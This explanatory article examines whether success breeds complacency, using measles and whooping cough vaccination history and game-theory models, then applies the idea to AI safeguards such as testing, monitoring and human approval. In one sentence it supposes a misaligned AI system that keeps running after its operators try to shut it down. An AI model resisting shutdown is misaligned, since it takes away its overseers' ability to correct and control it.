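# Complacency after success in vaccination and AI safety

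## The claim that success breeds complacency

Complacency after success is the idea, from public health, that people come to neglect a protection because it has worked so well. When a vaccine makes a disease rare, parents who have never seen the disease stop fearing it, some stop vaccinating their children, and the disease returns. The idea may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies have put AI systems into wide use, and none of these systems has yet caused a visible catastrophe. If people stay careful only while they can see the harm, they should already be growing less careful about AI safety.

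Complacency here means taking fewer precautions against a hazard because it seems less dangerous than it is. By this definition, health authorities were not complacent when they stopped routine smallpox vaccination after the virus was eradicated, because the danger really had fallen.

### Five links, with measles as the example

The claim is easier to test in pieces. Call anything that lowers the chance or size of a harm a safeguard, and call how likely and how bad a person believes a harm to be its perceived risk, which can differ a good deal from the actual risk. The claim is then a chain of five links, each of which is supposed to bring about the next:

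1. A safeguard works.
2. Visible harm falls.
3. Perceived risk falls.
4. Protective effort falls.
5. Harm returns.

Measles in the United States seems to have gone through every step of the chain. A vaccine became available in 1963. In the decade before, according to the CDC's *History of Measles*, the virus infected an estimated 3 to 4 million Americans a year, and nearly every child caught it by the age of 15. Among the reported cases, 400 to 500 people died each year and 48,000 went to hospital. *Risk of disease and willingness to vaccinate in the United States* (Baumgaertner, Ridenhour and colleagues, 2020) reports that cases then fell from hundreds of thousands a year to between 1,000 and 10,000 by the 1980s and under 1,000 by 2000. That year the country eliminated measles, meaning that the virus had stopped spreading continuously.

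A generation later, in April 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,653 adults and found that 83% were not worried that they or a relative would catch measles in the next three months. Coverage with the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) also fell among kindergarten children, from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026).

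Measles then came back in the United States. The country had fewer than 300 cases in 2024. By mid-November 2026 it had 5,412 cases and ten deaths for the year, according to *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (ABC News, 2026). On 17 November, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026), which rules on elimination in the region, announced that Bolivia, Mexico and the United States had all lost their measles elimination status.

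Told this way the story fits the claim neatly, perhaps too neatly. Take the timing. Measles had been close to absent for two decades when coverage still stood at 95.2%, and Georgetown's analysts date the decline from the COVID-19 pandemic. If forgetting alone drove parents' decisions, one would expect a slide much earlier. (There was some: Baumgaertner and colleagues cite a doubling of non-medical exemptions across California schools, from 1.5% to 3%, between 2007 and 2013.)

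The figures on worry are also hard to interpret. Most adults have had either the vaccine or the disease, so they may be right to be calm about catching measles, as the Annenberg centre's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, pointed out. Perceived likelihood and perceived severity moved in opposite directions. The centre's survey of late November 2025, reported in *As Measles Cases Rise, Views of MMR Vaccine Safety and Effectiveness* (2025), found 13% worried about catching the disease, down from 17% in April, although the year's cases had climbed to nearly 2,000. Yet 68% thought it would be bad to have measles, up from 58% in 2022. The wording of the question matters too. When KFF (2025), a health research organisation, asked about the outbreak itself, 51% of adults were at least somewhat worried.

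### Herd immunity

Even a small drop in vaccination coverage, from 95% to 92%, can bring a disease back if it ends herd immunity, the state in which enough people are immune that an infection cannot keep spreading.

In a population where nobody is immune, one infected person passes the disease to *R* others on average. If a share *p* of the population is immune, only 1 − *p* of those contacts can catch it, so the average falls to *R*(1 − *p*). An outbreak dies out when that number stays below one, which requires *p* to be greater than 1 − 1/*R*. For whooping cough in England and Wales in the 1970s, the Open University's *Perceived risk of vaccination* puts *R* at 16 to 18, which gives a threshold of about 94%. For measles, health officials use 95% vaccination as the working threshold, and by Georgetown's count all but 11 US states were below it in 2025–26.

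The herd immunity threshold for measles is a rule of thumb. *Forgotten, but not forgiven* (Palacios, 2018) cites estimates of *R* from 3.7 to 203.3, depending on birth rates, crowding and national development. Unvaccinated people also cluster, so the virus can spread freely in a school or town even when national coverage is high. Small changes in coverage still matter because outbreaks depend on the unprotected share of the population. Among American kindergartners, the share without the full doses rose from 4.8% to 7.6%, an increase of more than half.

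Herd immunity also hides the early stages of a decline in vaccination. While coverage stays above the threshold, other people's vaccinations keep an unvaccinated child fairly safe. This makes it tempting to free ride, relying on that protection while avoiding the burden of vaccination. Coverage can therefore slip for some time with few visible effects, and by the time outbreaks reveal the decline, a pool of susceptible children has already built up.

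### Complacency is one cause among three

In 2012 the World Health Organization's advisory group on immunisation, SAGE, set up a working group to find out why people turn down vaccines they could have. The SAGE Working Group on Vaccine Hesitancy (2014) defined vaccine hesitancy as delaying or refusing vaccines although they are available, and sorted its causes under three headings:

- **Confidence** is trust in the vaccine, in the health service that delivers it and in the motives of the officials who recommend it.
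- **Complacency** exists where people see little risk in the disease and so do not think vaccination necessary.
- **Convenience** covers price, distance, language and how pleasant or tiresome the service is to use.

The group named the success of immunisation programmes as one source of complacency and called the effect paradoxical. It also named other sources. A parent with more pressing problems, for instance, may put off vaccination without having any view about measles.

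Any of these causes can lead to the same act. An earlier paper by the group, *What influences vaccine acceptance* (2013), gives the example of parents who don't follow the vaccination schedule. Some may think it includes too many vaccines too early, some may have no transport to the clinic, and some may not see why a booster matters. More dialogue might help the first group, a nearer clinic would help the second, and a reminder of what the disease does might persuade the third. So a fall in coverage alone is not evidence of complacency. The working group went further and said that coverage figures are not a reliable indicator of hesitancy either, because coverage also falls when a clinic runs out of vaccine.

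Complacency explains at most part of the gap in American measles vaccination, and nobody has measured how much. The CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, updated in August 2026, reports about 280,000 kindergartners without proof of full MMR vaccination but only about 155,000 with an exemption from any vaccine. At least 125,000 children therefore had neither proof of full vaccination nor a recorded exemption, and some of them may only have had a missing form or a missed appointment. The share of adults who rate the MMR vaccine as safe also fell, from 88% in 2022 to 83% in late 2025 in the Annenberg surveys. Patrick Jamieson, who directs Annenberg's health communication institute, blamed "fears driven by misinformation". There is also a political dispute over vaccines, in which medical organisations have criticised the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., for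 his statements on vaccines and for cutting the list of recommended childhood shots.

The causes are hard to separate in practice, which makes measurement harder. According to the Open University, as a disease becomes rare, the risk from the vaccine stays the same but seems larger by comparison. A rare side effect that parents would have accepted during an epidemic becomes a reason to refuse the vaccine. The standard model of how an immunisation programme develops, which Robert Chen and colleagues published in 1994, places the loss of public confidence at this point. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Anaphylaxis*, a set of recommendations by French allergists, describes how coverage peaks, a few adverse events draw heavy media attention, trust and then coverage fall, and the disease returns. On this account, fading fear of the disease makes a loss of trust more likely, but a safety scare is the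 visible cause of the fall in coverage.

In 2018, Baumgaertner and colleagues surveyed 2,411 Americans to see how perceived risk affects willingness to vaccinate when trust and access stay constant. They described an outbreak of an invented disease and asked how many local cases it would take before respondents got vaccinated. When the description mentioned illness but no deaths, 48% were willing with no local cases and 87% at 100 cases. When it included deaths, willingness rose from 53% to 92%. These are stated intentions about imaginary diseases, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but people were less willing to vaccinate when there were fewer cases, as the complacency argument requires. Still, about half of the respondents would have taken the vaccine with no local cases.

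### The preparedness paradox

Columbia Mailman School's *The Vaccine Conundrum* begins, "When vaccines work, nothing happens." It reports on a symposium where the paediatrician Paul Offit described vaccines as victims of their own success. Parents needed no persuading when measles and polio were common, but Offit said vaccines are now a "matter of faith".

His point is known as the preparedness paradox, which holds that successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been serious. This is a different mistake from misjudging the current risk. An American parent in 2010 who thought her child was unlikely to encounter measles was right, but she would have been wrong to conclude that measles had never been much of a threat. Because of the vaccine, she didn't see the wards of sick children that would have corrected her. The absence of harm is consistent with both a danger that was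 averted and one that never existed. For measles, records from before 1963 show that the danger was real. A hazard that people guard against from the start leaves no such records, and the worst dangers people fear from AI are of this kind.

### What AI safeguards are for

An AI system is deployed once people use it for real tasks, for example when customers talk to a chatbot, a hospital uses a model to read scans, or a programmer lets an agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) edit and run code. One safeguard is testing before release, in which the developer or an outside evaluator might try to get the system to help with a weapon, or check whether it breaks its instructions in a simulated office. Another is monitoring after release, in which people and automated filters scan the system's activity for misuse and strange behaviour. A third is requiring human approval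 for some actions, so an agent cannot delete a database or pay an invoice until a person agrees.

Alignment research intervenes earlier, by trying to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Researchers look for training methods that prevent this and for ways to tell whether the methods worked. All of these safeguards have immediate drawbacks. Tests delay a release, approval slows the user down, and research takes staff and computing power that could have gone into a better product. As with a vaccine, the benefit is that a harmful event does not happen.

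The harms from AI differ enormously in size. Everyday harms include invented facts in a legal filing, faulty code, a leaked customer record or bad advice to someone in distress. They happen often, and people can count them. A catastrophe would be something like mass death or a lasting loss of human control. It could happen if, for example, an attacker used AI to build a biological weapon or a misaligned system kept running after its operators tried to shut it down.

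The measles story applies fairly directly to everyday harms from AI. A system improves, its errors become rare, and its users relax. The story fits catastrophe less well, because visible harm has been zero from the start. Good safeguards would produce that record, but so would systems still too weak to do great damage. A single system can also often invent facts without anyone having seen it cause serious harm, and it is not obvious which record people go by when they decide how careful to be.

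The three causes of vaccine hesitancy have counterparts in AI safety. A developer that drops a week of testing because the tests never turn anything up may be complacent. If it drops the week because a rival is about to release, the problem is closer to convenience, and if its engineers think the tests measure nothing useful, the problem is confidence. An outsider who sees that the week was dropped can't tell which of these causes was responsible.

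### Three kinds of attention

"Attention to AI safety" covers people who see different evidence and control different safeguards, and their attention may not rise and fall together. In vaccination, for example, the share of Americans who wanted schools to require the MMR vaccine rose from 63% to 70% in the Annenberg surveys between August 2023 and April 2025, while kindergarten coverage was falling. Similarly, a programmer might stop reading the code her AI agent writes in the same month that she tells a pollster AI frightens her.

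The individual user's attention is the checking one person does, such as reading code before running it or opening the source behind a citation. Users get feedback many times a day, and if the system is good, nearly all of it is reassuring. Do they check less as the system keeps being right, and do they then miss the errors that remain?

Developers see more signs of trouble than anyone else, including failed tests, odd logs and incidents that never reach the news. They also bear the cost of every delay. The question is whether a run of releases without disaster leads them to test less, lower their bar for release, or treat breaches of their own rules as normal.

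The public knows AI mostly from the news and from using chatbots, and governments answer to the public as well as to experts. Together, the public and governments control laws, inspections and research budgets. The claim needs evidence that public concern and the political will to regulate decline as time passes without the catastrophe that experts warn about.

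## How falling disease weakens the reason to vaccinate

A parent can free ride on other families' vaccinations without being complacent. She may know exactly how common measles is and what it does, but decline the vaccine because it now does little for her own child. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to calculate how far coverage falls when every parent reasons this way.

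### One parent's choice

*Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) sets out the standard version of the game. It represents the parent's beliefs as a single number, the relative risk *r*, which is the perceived chance of serious harm from the vaccine divided by the perceived chance of serious harm from the infection if the child catches it. An *r* of 0.01 means the vaccine seems a hundredth as dangerous as the infection.

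The chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease, π(*p*), depends on the share *p* of children who get the vaccine. If one infection counts as a burden of 1, vaccinating carries a burden of *r*, and not vaccinating carries an average burden of π(*p*). A self-interested parent therefore vaccinates only while π(*p*) is greater than *r*.

We can find π(*p*) by considering a disease that circulates at a steady level in a population where births balance deaths, as *Vaccination dilemma on an evolving social network* (2019) does. We also assume that the vaccine is perfect and given at birth.

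1. At a steady level, each infected person infects exactly one other. Since an infected person would infect *R* others if everybody were susceptible, the susceptible share of the population must be 1/*R*.
2. Each year's newborns add to the susceptible pool in proportion to 1 − *p*, the share left unvaccinated.
3. Some people leave the pool by dying of other causes without ever catching the disease. Because the birth and death rates are equal, they leave in proportion to 1/*R*.
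4. So a fraction 1/(*R*(1 − *p*)) of unvaccinated people escape infection for life, and the rest catch it:

π(*p*) = 1 − 1/(*R*(1 − *p*))

This chance reaches zero when *p* = 1 − 1/*R*, which is the herd immunity threshold, and stays there at any higher coverage. Setting π(*p*) equal to *r* gives the coverage at which parents have no reason to change their behaviour:

*p*\* = 1 − 1/(*R*(1 − *r*))

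If coverage is above *p*\*, the risk of infection is smaller than the risk parents see in the vaccine, and some stop vaccinating. If it is below, infection is the bigger risk and some start again. Coverage therefore settles at *p*\*, a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by switching alone. As long as the vaccine seems to carry any risk, *r* is above zero and *p*\* lies below the herd immunity threshold. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact formula for π. Balabanova and Duong (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, prove for a whole family of infection curves that equilibrium coverage falls as *r* rises and approaches the threshold as *r* shrinks to zero.

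The free riders don't even come out ahead. At equilibrium an unvaccinated child's expected cost, π(*p*\*), is equal to *r*, exactly what the vaccinated child pays. If slightly more families vaccinated and coverage reached the threshold, vaccinated children would be no worse off and unvaccinated children would face no infection at all. Everybody would do at least as well, but no single parent can bring this about, and once it came about each would have a reason to leave it to the others. (AI developers face a game of this kind only if one company's safeguards also protect the others.)

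### Rare disease alone costs little coverage

How big is the shortfall? For a disease about as infectious as measles, with *R* = 15, the threshold is 93.3%. The formula gives these values:

| Vaccination coverage | Chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease |
|---|---|
| 30% | 90% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 86.7% | 50% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 92% | 17% |
| 93.27% | 1% |
| 93.33% or more | 0 |

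At equilibrium, the chance of infection equals *r*, so the right-hand column also shows how dangerous the vaccine must seem, relative to the disease, for coverage to settle at the level on the left. At *r* = 0.01, coverage settles at 93.27%, less than a tenth of a percentage point below the threshold. That gap is enough to keep the disease circulating, but a health official would hardly notice it in the coverage figures. For coverage to fall to 90%, parents must think the vaccine is a third as dangerous as the disease. If they think it is half as dangerous (*r* = 0.5), coverage falls to 86.7%.

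The incentive alone explains why a voluntary programme struggles to eliminate a disease, but not why vaccination would collapse. A large fall in vaccination requires a large rise in *r*, and the obvious cause of such a rise is a scare about the vaccine.

Another possible source of a higher *r* is closer to what people usually mean by complacency. The perceived harm of the infection is the denominator of *r*, so *r* is also higher for a parent who has never seen measles and thinks of it as a rash and a few days off school. But for this alone to raise *r* from 0.01 to a third, with views of the vaccine unchanged, the disease would have to seem about a thirtieth as bad as before. Recent American opinion also moved the other way, with the share who thought it would be bad to have measles rising between 2022 and 2025 in the Annenberg surveys.

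Bauch and Earn also concluded that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to cause a larger decline in coverage for more infectious diseases. The formula above agrees for severe scares. If parents come to think the vaccine is worse than the disease, coverage falls to zero, and the fall is larger when *R* is high because coverage starts higher. For milder scares, the formula gives a larger decline for less infectious diseases. Raising *r* from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers equilibrium coverage by about 7 percentage points when *R* is 15, and by about 20 points when *R* is 5.

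Self-interest alone does not explain real vaccination coverage. *Rapid emergence of free-riding behavior in new pediatric immunization programs*, a modelling paper on new childhood vaccines, finds an equilibrium coverage of 100% for children born in the first few years, when the disease is still widespread, and then a significant drop within two to five years. Yet more than half a century after the measles vaccine arrived, American coverage was 95.2%, above the threshold for *R* = 15 at which a purely self-interested parent would see no point in vaccinating. The game-theory model leaves out school vaccine requirements, doctors' recommendations and habit.

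People playing for stakes in a laboratory follow the theory more closely, but not completely. *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* tested four versions of the choice. As the theory predicted, average coverage was below the herd immunity threshold in two versions and above it in another. In the version with the fewest vaccinations, players still chose to vaccinate 24% of the time, more than the theory predicts for self-interested players.

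### Copying other parents

Few parents calculate an equilibrium. Many look at what other families do and how it turned out. In 2005 Bauch built this into the game, and Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019) restate his model in *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model*. Let *x* be the share of parents who vaccinate and *I* the share of the population now infected. Then *x* changes at the rate

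d*x*/d*t* = κ*x*(1 − *x*)(ω*I* − 1)

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) measures how often parents who vaccinate meet parents who don't. It is small when nearly everybody makes the same choice, because parents then have few people to copy who chose differently. κ sets how quickly people copy one another. The bracket shows which choice seems to be doing better. Parents judge the danger of infection by the number of current cases, *I*, and ω measures how strongly they respond to those cases relative to the risk they see in the vaccine. Vaccinating looks better and spreads when *I* is above 1/ω, and refusing spreads when *I* is below it.

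If everyone vaccinates and the disease disappears, *I* is zero and the bracket equals −1. A single family that refuses the vaccine then seems to have made the better choice, and others begin to copy it. Full vaccination is therefore unstable in this model, no matter how deadly the disease is.

Refusal spreads gradually, and herd immunity keeps cases low at first, so refusing still looks sensible while the number of susceptible children grows. When an outbreak comes, parents see it and more of them vaccinate. But the outbreak also leaves fewer children susceptible, so cases fall and parents again see less reason to vaccinate. Parents respond to current infections, which depend on choices made over several earlier years, and this delay makes vaccination overshoot in both directions.

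The waves last only if people copy each other quickly and respond strongly to cases, and the swings get larger as copying speeds up or responses strengthen. Otherwise, coverage and disease settle at steady levels.

The review *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) describes a related model of a measles-like disease with *R* = 15, in which three quarters of parents always vaccinate and the rest respond to infections they remember for an average of four months. Coverage climbs to 96% during epidemics, above the elimination threshold. But its long-run average stays below 80%, and epidemics return about every 12 years because vaccination rises too late and falls too soon to eliminate the disease.

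These results don't seem to depend on assuming that parents weigh benefits against drawbacks, whether directly or by copying others. Voinson, Billiard and Alvergne (2015), in *Beyond Rational Decision-Making*, dropped that assumption. Their simulated people hold an opinion for or against vaccines, which affects how they interpret the same news. Supporters give more weight to harm from the disease, and sceptics to harm from the vaccine. Events and the majority's opinion can change their minds. The infection never died out under any of the settings they tried, and for moderately contagious diseases vaccination coverage rose and fell in waves. A tendency to side with the majority didn't cause the waves, but it slowed the population's response to changes in the disease.

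### Slow recovery after a scare

Bauch and Earn predicted that coverage would be hard to restore after a scare, even if people largely stopped fearing the vaccine. The table above shows part of the reason. Suppose a scare pushes coverage down to 80% and then ends, so that *r* returns to 0.01. Once the disease has come back, an unvaccinated child has a 67% chance of infection, and the case for vaccinating is very strong. At 92% coverage the chance is 17%, and at 93% it is about 5%. Each family that returns to vaccination reduces the next family's reason to do so, so the last part of the recovery is the slowest.

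Vaccination rates can also be slow to start recovering after a scare. Many parents become frightened at the same time, but calm news coverage alone isn't enough to bring them back. According to Gavi's *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices fuel outbreaks*, health services have to rebuild trust while each parent waits for others to go first.

During the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine scare in England and Wales, coverage fell quickly and recovered slowly, as predicted. Reports of harm from the vaccine began in 1974, and coverage reached its lowest point, about 30%, in 1978. It took another fourteen years, until 1992, to reach 91%, according to Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), in *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*. The same pattern would appear if parents had taken a long time to trust the vaccine again, with no free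 riding involved.

### Two British scares as a test

Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012) tried to separate these explanations in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*. They used coverage and case records from England and Wales for the pertussis vaccine scare of the 1970s and the later scare over a supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

In their full model, parents copied one another and responded to disease, as in Bauch's equation. The researchers compared it with three simpler versions: one with only the copying, one with only the response to disease, and one with neither, so that coverage mirrored the current fear of the vaccine. None of the four models explained where that fear came from. Instead, the researchers imposed a curve that started at a normal level, rose when the scare began and later fell, and they fitted its size and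 timing to the coverage data. They tried five curve shapes, from the simplest, with three adjustable numbers, to the most flexible, with five.

Combining four versions with five curves gave 20 candidate models for each scare. Bauch and Bhattacharyya scored them with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra adjustable number. They did this twice, first using recorded cases and then using cases from a simulated epidemic.

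With the four less flexible curves, the full model generally did better than the other models. Copying explained why coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point after the first alarming reports, and the response to disease explained small fluctuations in the recovery. Between 1982 and 1987 whooping cough peaked twice, and vaccination rose shortly after each peak. The full model reproduced this pattern, although it put the first peak a year too early and made the rises in vaccination too large. These fluctuations are probably the best evidence in the British data that parents return to vaccination when disease is visible.

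The flexible curve alone, with no copying and no response to disease, scored better than the full model in three of the four comparisons. The exception was MMR with a simulated epidemic, where the full model with one of the simplest curves beat all the other candidates. Bauch and Bhattacharyya pointed out that a curve with enough adjustable numbers can always match the data, and that they knew little about how fear of the vaccine had really changed, so they did not pick a best model. They argued only that copying and feedback improve the fit while adding little or no complexity.

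The forecasts were a harder test of the model, and the results were mixed. When fitted to pertussis data up to 1977, the model predicted the following decade badly. With data from 1978 added, the year of the first large outbreak, it predicted both coverage and cases fairly well up to 1988. For MMR, the forecasts became good only from 2005, when coverage was already clearly recovering. The curve used for these forecasts also assumed that fear of the vaccine would fade steadily from the start, so some recovery was built in, though the model still had to predict its speed and fluctuations.

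In both scares, the imposed curve produced most of the large fall in coverage. For the model to match the data, the perceived risk of the vaccine had to jump about 27-fold for pertussis and about fourfold for MMR. Bauch and Bhattacharyya inferred those jumps, which nobody had measured, from the same coverage figures they were trying to explain. Low levels of disease may have made parents more willing to listen to a scare, but the model can't show this because the scare is one of its inputs.

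### Why smallpox disappeared anyway

Smallpox was eradicated worldwide by 1980, although many places left vaccination to individual choice, and people often kept choosing it even as outbreaks became rare. Perisic and Bauch (2009) addressed this objection to the claim that voluntary vaccination can't eliminate a disease in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*.

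They traced the trouble to the simple game's assumption that the population is perfectly mixed, so that a person is as likely to catch the disease from a stranger across the country as from someone in the same house. Under that assumption, when a disease is rare, everyone's risk is tiny and nobody has much reason to get vaccinated. But smallpox spread mainly through prolonged face-to-face contact. During an outbreak, most people ran no risk, while those close to a patient were in great danger and could see that they were.

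Perisic and Bauch simulated 5,000 people with an average of ten close contacts each. In the basic version, an infected person had a 2% chance each day of infecting a given contact, and 30% of those infected died. People believed that the vaccine killed one recipient in a thousand, far more than the real smallpox vaccine did. Every day, each unvaccinated person checked for sick contacts and compared the risks of getting vaccinated and staying unvaccinated.

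A person with one sick contact has a 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%, chance of catching the disease that day and dying of it. That is six times the perceived risk of the vaccine, so the person gets vaccinated. The people around each patient all do the same, forming a protective ring that stops the outbreak after a few cases. Self-interest therefore leads to eradication here, although it prevents eradication in the mixed population.

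Suppose instead that everyone has 100 contacts and the chance of transmission to each is ten times lower, so that the overall danger stays about the same. One sick contact now means a daily risk of death of only 0.06%, less than the perceived risk of the vaccine. People wait until several contacts are ill, and by then the disease has spread beyond them. In the simulations, voluntary vaccination failed this way once the number of contacts passed a certain point. When the simulations used the actual risk of the smallpox vaccine instead of the inflated one, voluntary vaccination worked at every number of contacts the researchers could simulate.

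This answer works well for smallpox but poorly for measles. The measles virus lingers in the air and can reach many people, each with a small chance of infection, much like the mixed population of the original game. The protective ring also depends on conditions that smallpox met. Patients had recognisable symptoms by the time they were infectious, and the vaccine could still prevent the disease if given within three days of exposure. If people spread an infection before they look ill, or if the vaccine takes weeks to work, their contacts may get vaccinated too late.

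Even in the reply, people in the simulation ignore the disease until it reaches someone they know. They succeed because the warning is local, unmistakable and early enough to act on.

Other models avoid the pessimistic result without changing how the disease spreads. In one model covered in the review *Statistical physics of vaccination*, parents fear the return of a disease even when there are no cases. If that fear alone keeps coverage above the threshold, the disease does not return. *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices in Determining the Outcome of Vaccination Programmes* adds a health service that keeps supplying information about the disease and the vaccine. This damps the waves and makes elimination possible, and with enough effort it can lead to everybody vaccinating. In both models, something other than current cases has to keep up demand for the vaccine.

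### A few people who never change their minds

Copying can also help refusal spread from a small group. Fu and colleagues simulated people deciding each season whether to get vaccinated, as they do for influenza. After each season, each person compares their outcome with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and tends to copy the neighbour's choice if the neighbour did better. Because people judge the choice by its outcome, an unvaccinated neighbour who was lucky enough to avoid infection seems to have made a good decision.

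The simulated population of 2,500 lived on a grid, each person interacting only with immediate neighbours. Coverage stayed high while the perceived burden of vaccination was low, then collapsed once that burden passed a critical level. To restore coverage, the burden had to fall considerably below that level, because refusal had become common and people were copying it. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it offers another explanation for slow recoveries.

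Fu and colleagues then gave 50 people, 2% of the population, a fixed belief that the vaccine carried an extra cost equal to a tenth of the cost of catching the disease. This more than halved the vaccination cost at which high coverage collapsed. The sceptics' neighbours, who had no objection to the vaccine, copied them and went unvaccinated.

Sceptics who could change their minds did much less damage than a small group that nobody could persuade. In another set of simulations, half the population started out averse to the vaccine, but beliefs spread by imitation, just as behaviour did. The averse group shrank to at most about 6%, and coverage was only slightly more fragile than it was without such beliefs.

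Copying the vaccination choices of social contacts can also leave refusers clustered together, which average coverage doesn't show. In *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, imitation raised overall coverage when vaccination cost little, but this clustering increased disease transmission.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to measles. Fu and colleagues did not fit their model to coverage records, and it showed hysteresis only when the vaccine's effectiveness was below a certain level. People can also drop out of a seasonal vaccine every year, while a child vaccinated against measles stays protected even if the parents later change their minds. A wave of refusal therefore leaves most older children immune, and the gap in protection grows only as new children are born.

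## What the vaccination record shows

Game theory helps explain how far coverage falls once parents fear a vaccine, but not why the fear starts. If success causes complacency, fear of the disease should fade before coverage falls. But coverage can also fall because parents stop trusting the vaccine, or because clinics fail to deliver it. Three historical episodes let us check which of these came first.

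### Whooping cough in England and Wales

Before England and Wales introduced the whooping cough vaccine in 1957, doctors reported around 100,000 cases a year, according to *Investigating the pertussis resurgence in England and Wales*. The vaccine cut that number, and cases stayed down until the 1970s.

In 1974, a study described 36 children who had suffered severe neurological complications after a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the review *Vaccine Hesitancy*, the media then ran tragic stories about disabled children, parents formed an Association of Parents of Vaccine-Damaged Children, and many doctors were unsure what to think. In the interview *Controversies and challenges of vaccination*, Elizabeth Miller, an epidemiologist who worked on the later safety studies, recalls that critics also claimed the vaccine barely worked. Parents who believed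 both claims had no reason to accept the vaccine, however much they feared whooping cough.

Fu and colleagues estimate that coverage fell to about 30%, while *Public Perception of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccinations on Social Media* reports a fall from 78.5% to 37%. (It dates that fall to 1971–1974, but the scare only began in 1974, so these may be the years in which the children were born.) The government's vaccine advisers warned that an epidemic would come in 1978 or 1979. It came then, and two more followed. Researchers needed several years to confirm that the vaccine was safe, partly because, as Miller points out, they had to run very large studies without desktop computers. Coverage did not recover until 1992.

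Trust in the vaccine fell first here, and abruptly. Whooping cough had been declining since the late 1950s, but vaccination coverage collapsed only in the few years after the publication of one report about 36 children. Fading fear of the disease may still have contributed. Parents who had nursed a child through whooping cough might have dismissed the report, but this is a guess without surveys of how much parents feared the disease in the 1960s.

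Whooping cough has since come back in England and Wales while coverage stayed high. The World Health Organization's advisers found that every country with a clear resurgence had switched six to nine years earlier from the original whole-cell vaccine to a newer acellular one, made from parts of the bacterium. So the return of a disease is weak evidence that people have become careless, because the safeguard itself may have got worse.

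### MMR after 1998

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper, now discredited, that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. Measles was already rare, with 56 confirmed cases in England and Wales that year. MMR coverage among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and in 2008 England and Wales had more than 1,300 confirmed cases of measles.

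Again, the decline seems to have begun with a loss of trust. Coverage had been above 90% while measles was already rare, and most of the fall came after the paper. Coverage fell much less than it had for whooping cough, but the damage to trust has lasted longer than the evidence justifies. *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* cites a meta-analysis of more than 1.2 million children that found no link with autism, and a Danish study of 657,461 births in which vaccinated children were, if anything, slightly less likely to have autism (a hazard ratio of 0.93, with a margin of error that included no difference). Yet in surveys, American parents still give autism as their most common reason for refusing MMR.

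Coverage in England recovered after 2004, but the recovery didn't last. The United Kingdom lost its measles elimination status in 2024, according to AJMC (2026). When 60 children in north London caught measles in early 2026, parents there learned that schools might exclude unvaccinated pupils.

### Measles in North America in 2025 and 2026

Measles has returned to all three large countries of North America, and apparently not for the same reasons.

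| Country | Cases in 2025 | Deaths in 2025 | Cases in 2026 | Elimination status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5,436 | 2 | 1,102 by mid-July | Lost November 2025 |
| Mexico | 6,428 | 24 | 12,120 by mid-July | Lost November 2026 |
| United States | 2,289 | 3 | 6,943 by 3 December | Lost November 2026 |

The Canadian and Mexican figures for 2025 come from a February alert by PAHO (2026), and those for 2026 from an August risk assessment by PAHO (2026). The American figures come from Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*, who reports an increase of 904 cases in the nine days to 3 December. PAHO had counted 2,260 American cases by mid-July, so about two thirds of the year's cases have come since then. The CDC lists 12 deaths for 2026, but state health departments count at least 15, and officials are still working out a common definition of a measles death. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000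 measles cases in 2026* (2026) reports that 775 patients went to hospital and that the year's total is the highest since 1991.

When Canada lost its measles elimination status in 2025, the Americas as a whole lost theirs too. Beauchemin (2026) reports in *Measles elimination status wiped off the map in the Americas* that Canada's main outbreak, of more than 6,400 cases, ended on 19 October 2026 and that the country could now regain the status. Some of the region's outbreaks began in close-knit Mennonite communities and spread to other places with low vaccination coverage.

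The large Texas measles outbreak of 2025 took hold in a community of this kind and was centred on Gaines County in West Texas. *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas* reports that kindergarten MMR coverage in the county fell from 92.6% in 2013–14 to 82.0% in 2024–25, while coverage across Texas fell from 98.5% to 94.3%. By August 2025 the state had confirmed 762 cases, 99 hospitalisations and two deaths. When health officials asked trusted local people why so few families vaccinated, many described a distrust of outside institutions and a preference for solving problems within the community, according to *Notes from the Field*. Some residents didn't want to talk to investigators, who concluded that many cases had probably gone unreported. It's hard to describe this as forgetting, because nothing suggests that these families had once feared measles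 enough to trust the health department and then stopped.

In Mexico, access looks like the bigger problem. Clinics gave only 69 million of the 91.6 million MMR doses that children needed between 2006 and 2024, according to *Nineteen-Year Evidence on Measles–Mumps–Rubella Immunization in Mexico*. The health services also bought about 24.6 million doses of a measles–rubella vaccine that nobody administered. Parents' reluctance could explain some unused doses, but purchases exceeded vaccinations in some years and fell short of them in others, which suggests poor management. Of the 29 people who died of measles across the Americas in 2025, 22 were indigenous. If complacency played a part in Mexico, it may have been among officials who no longer treated measles vaccination as urgent, but the dose counts can't show that.

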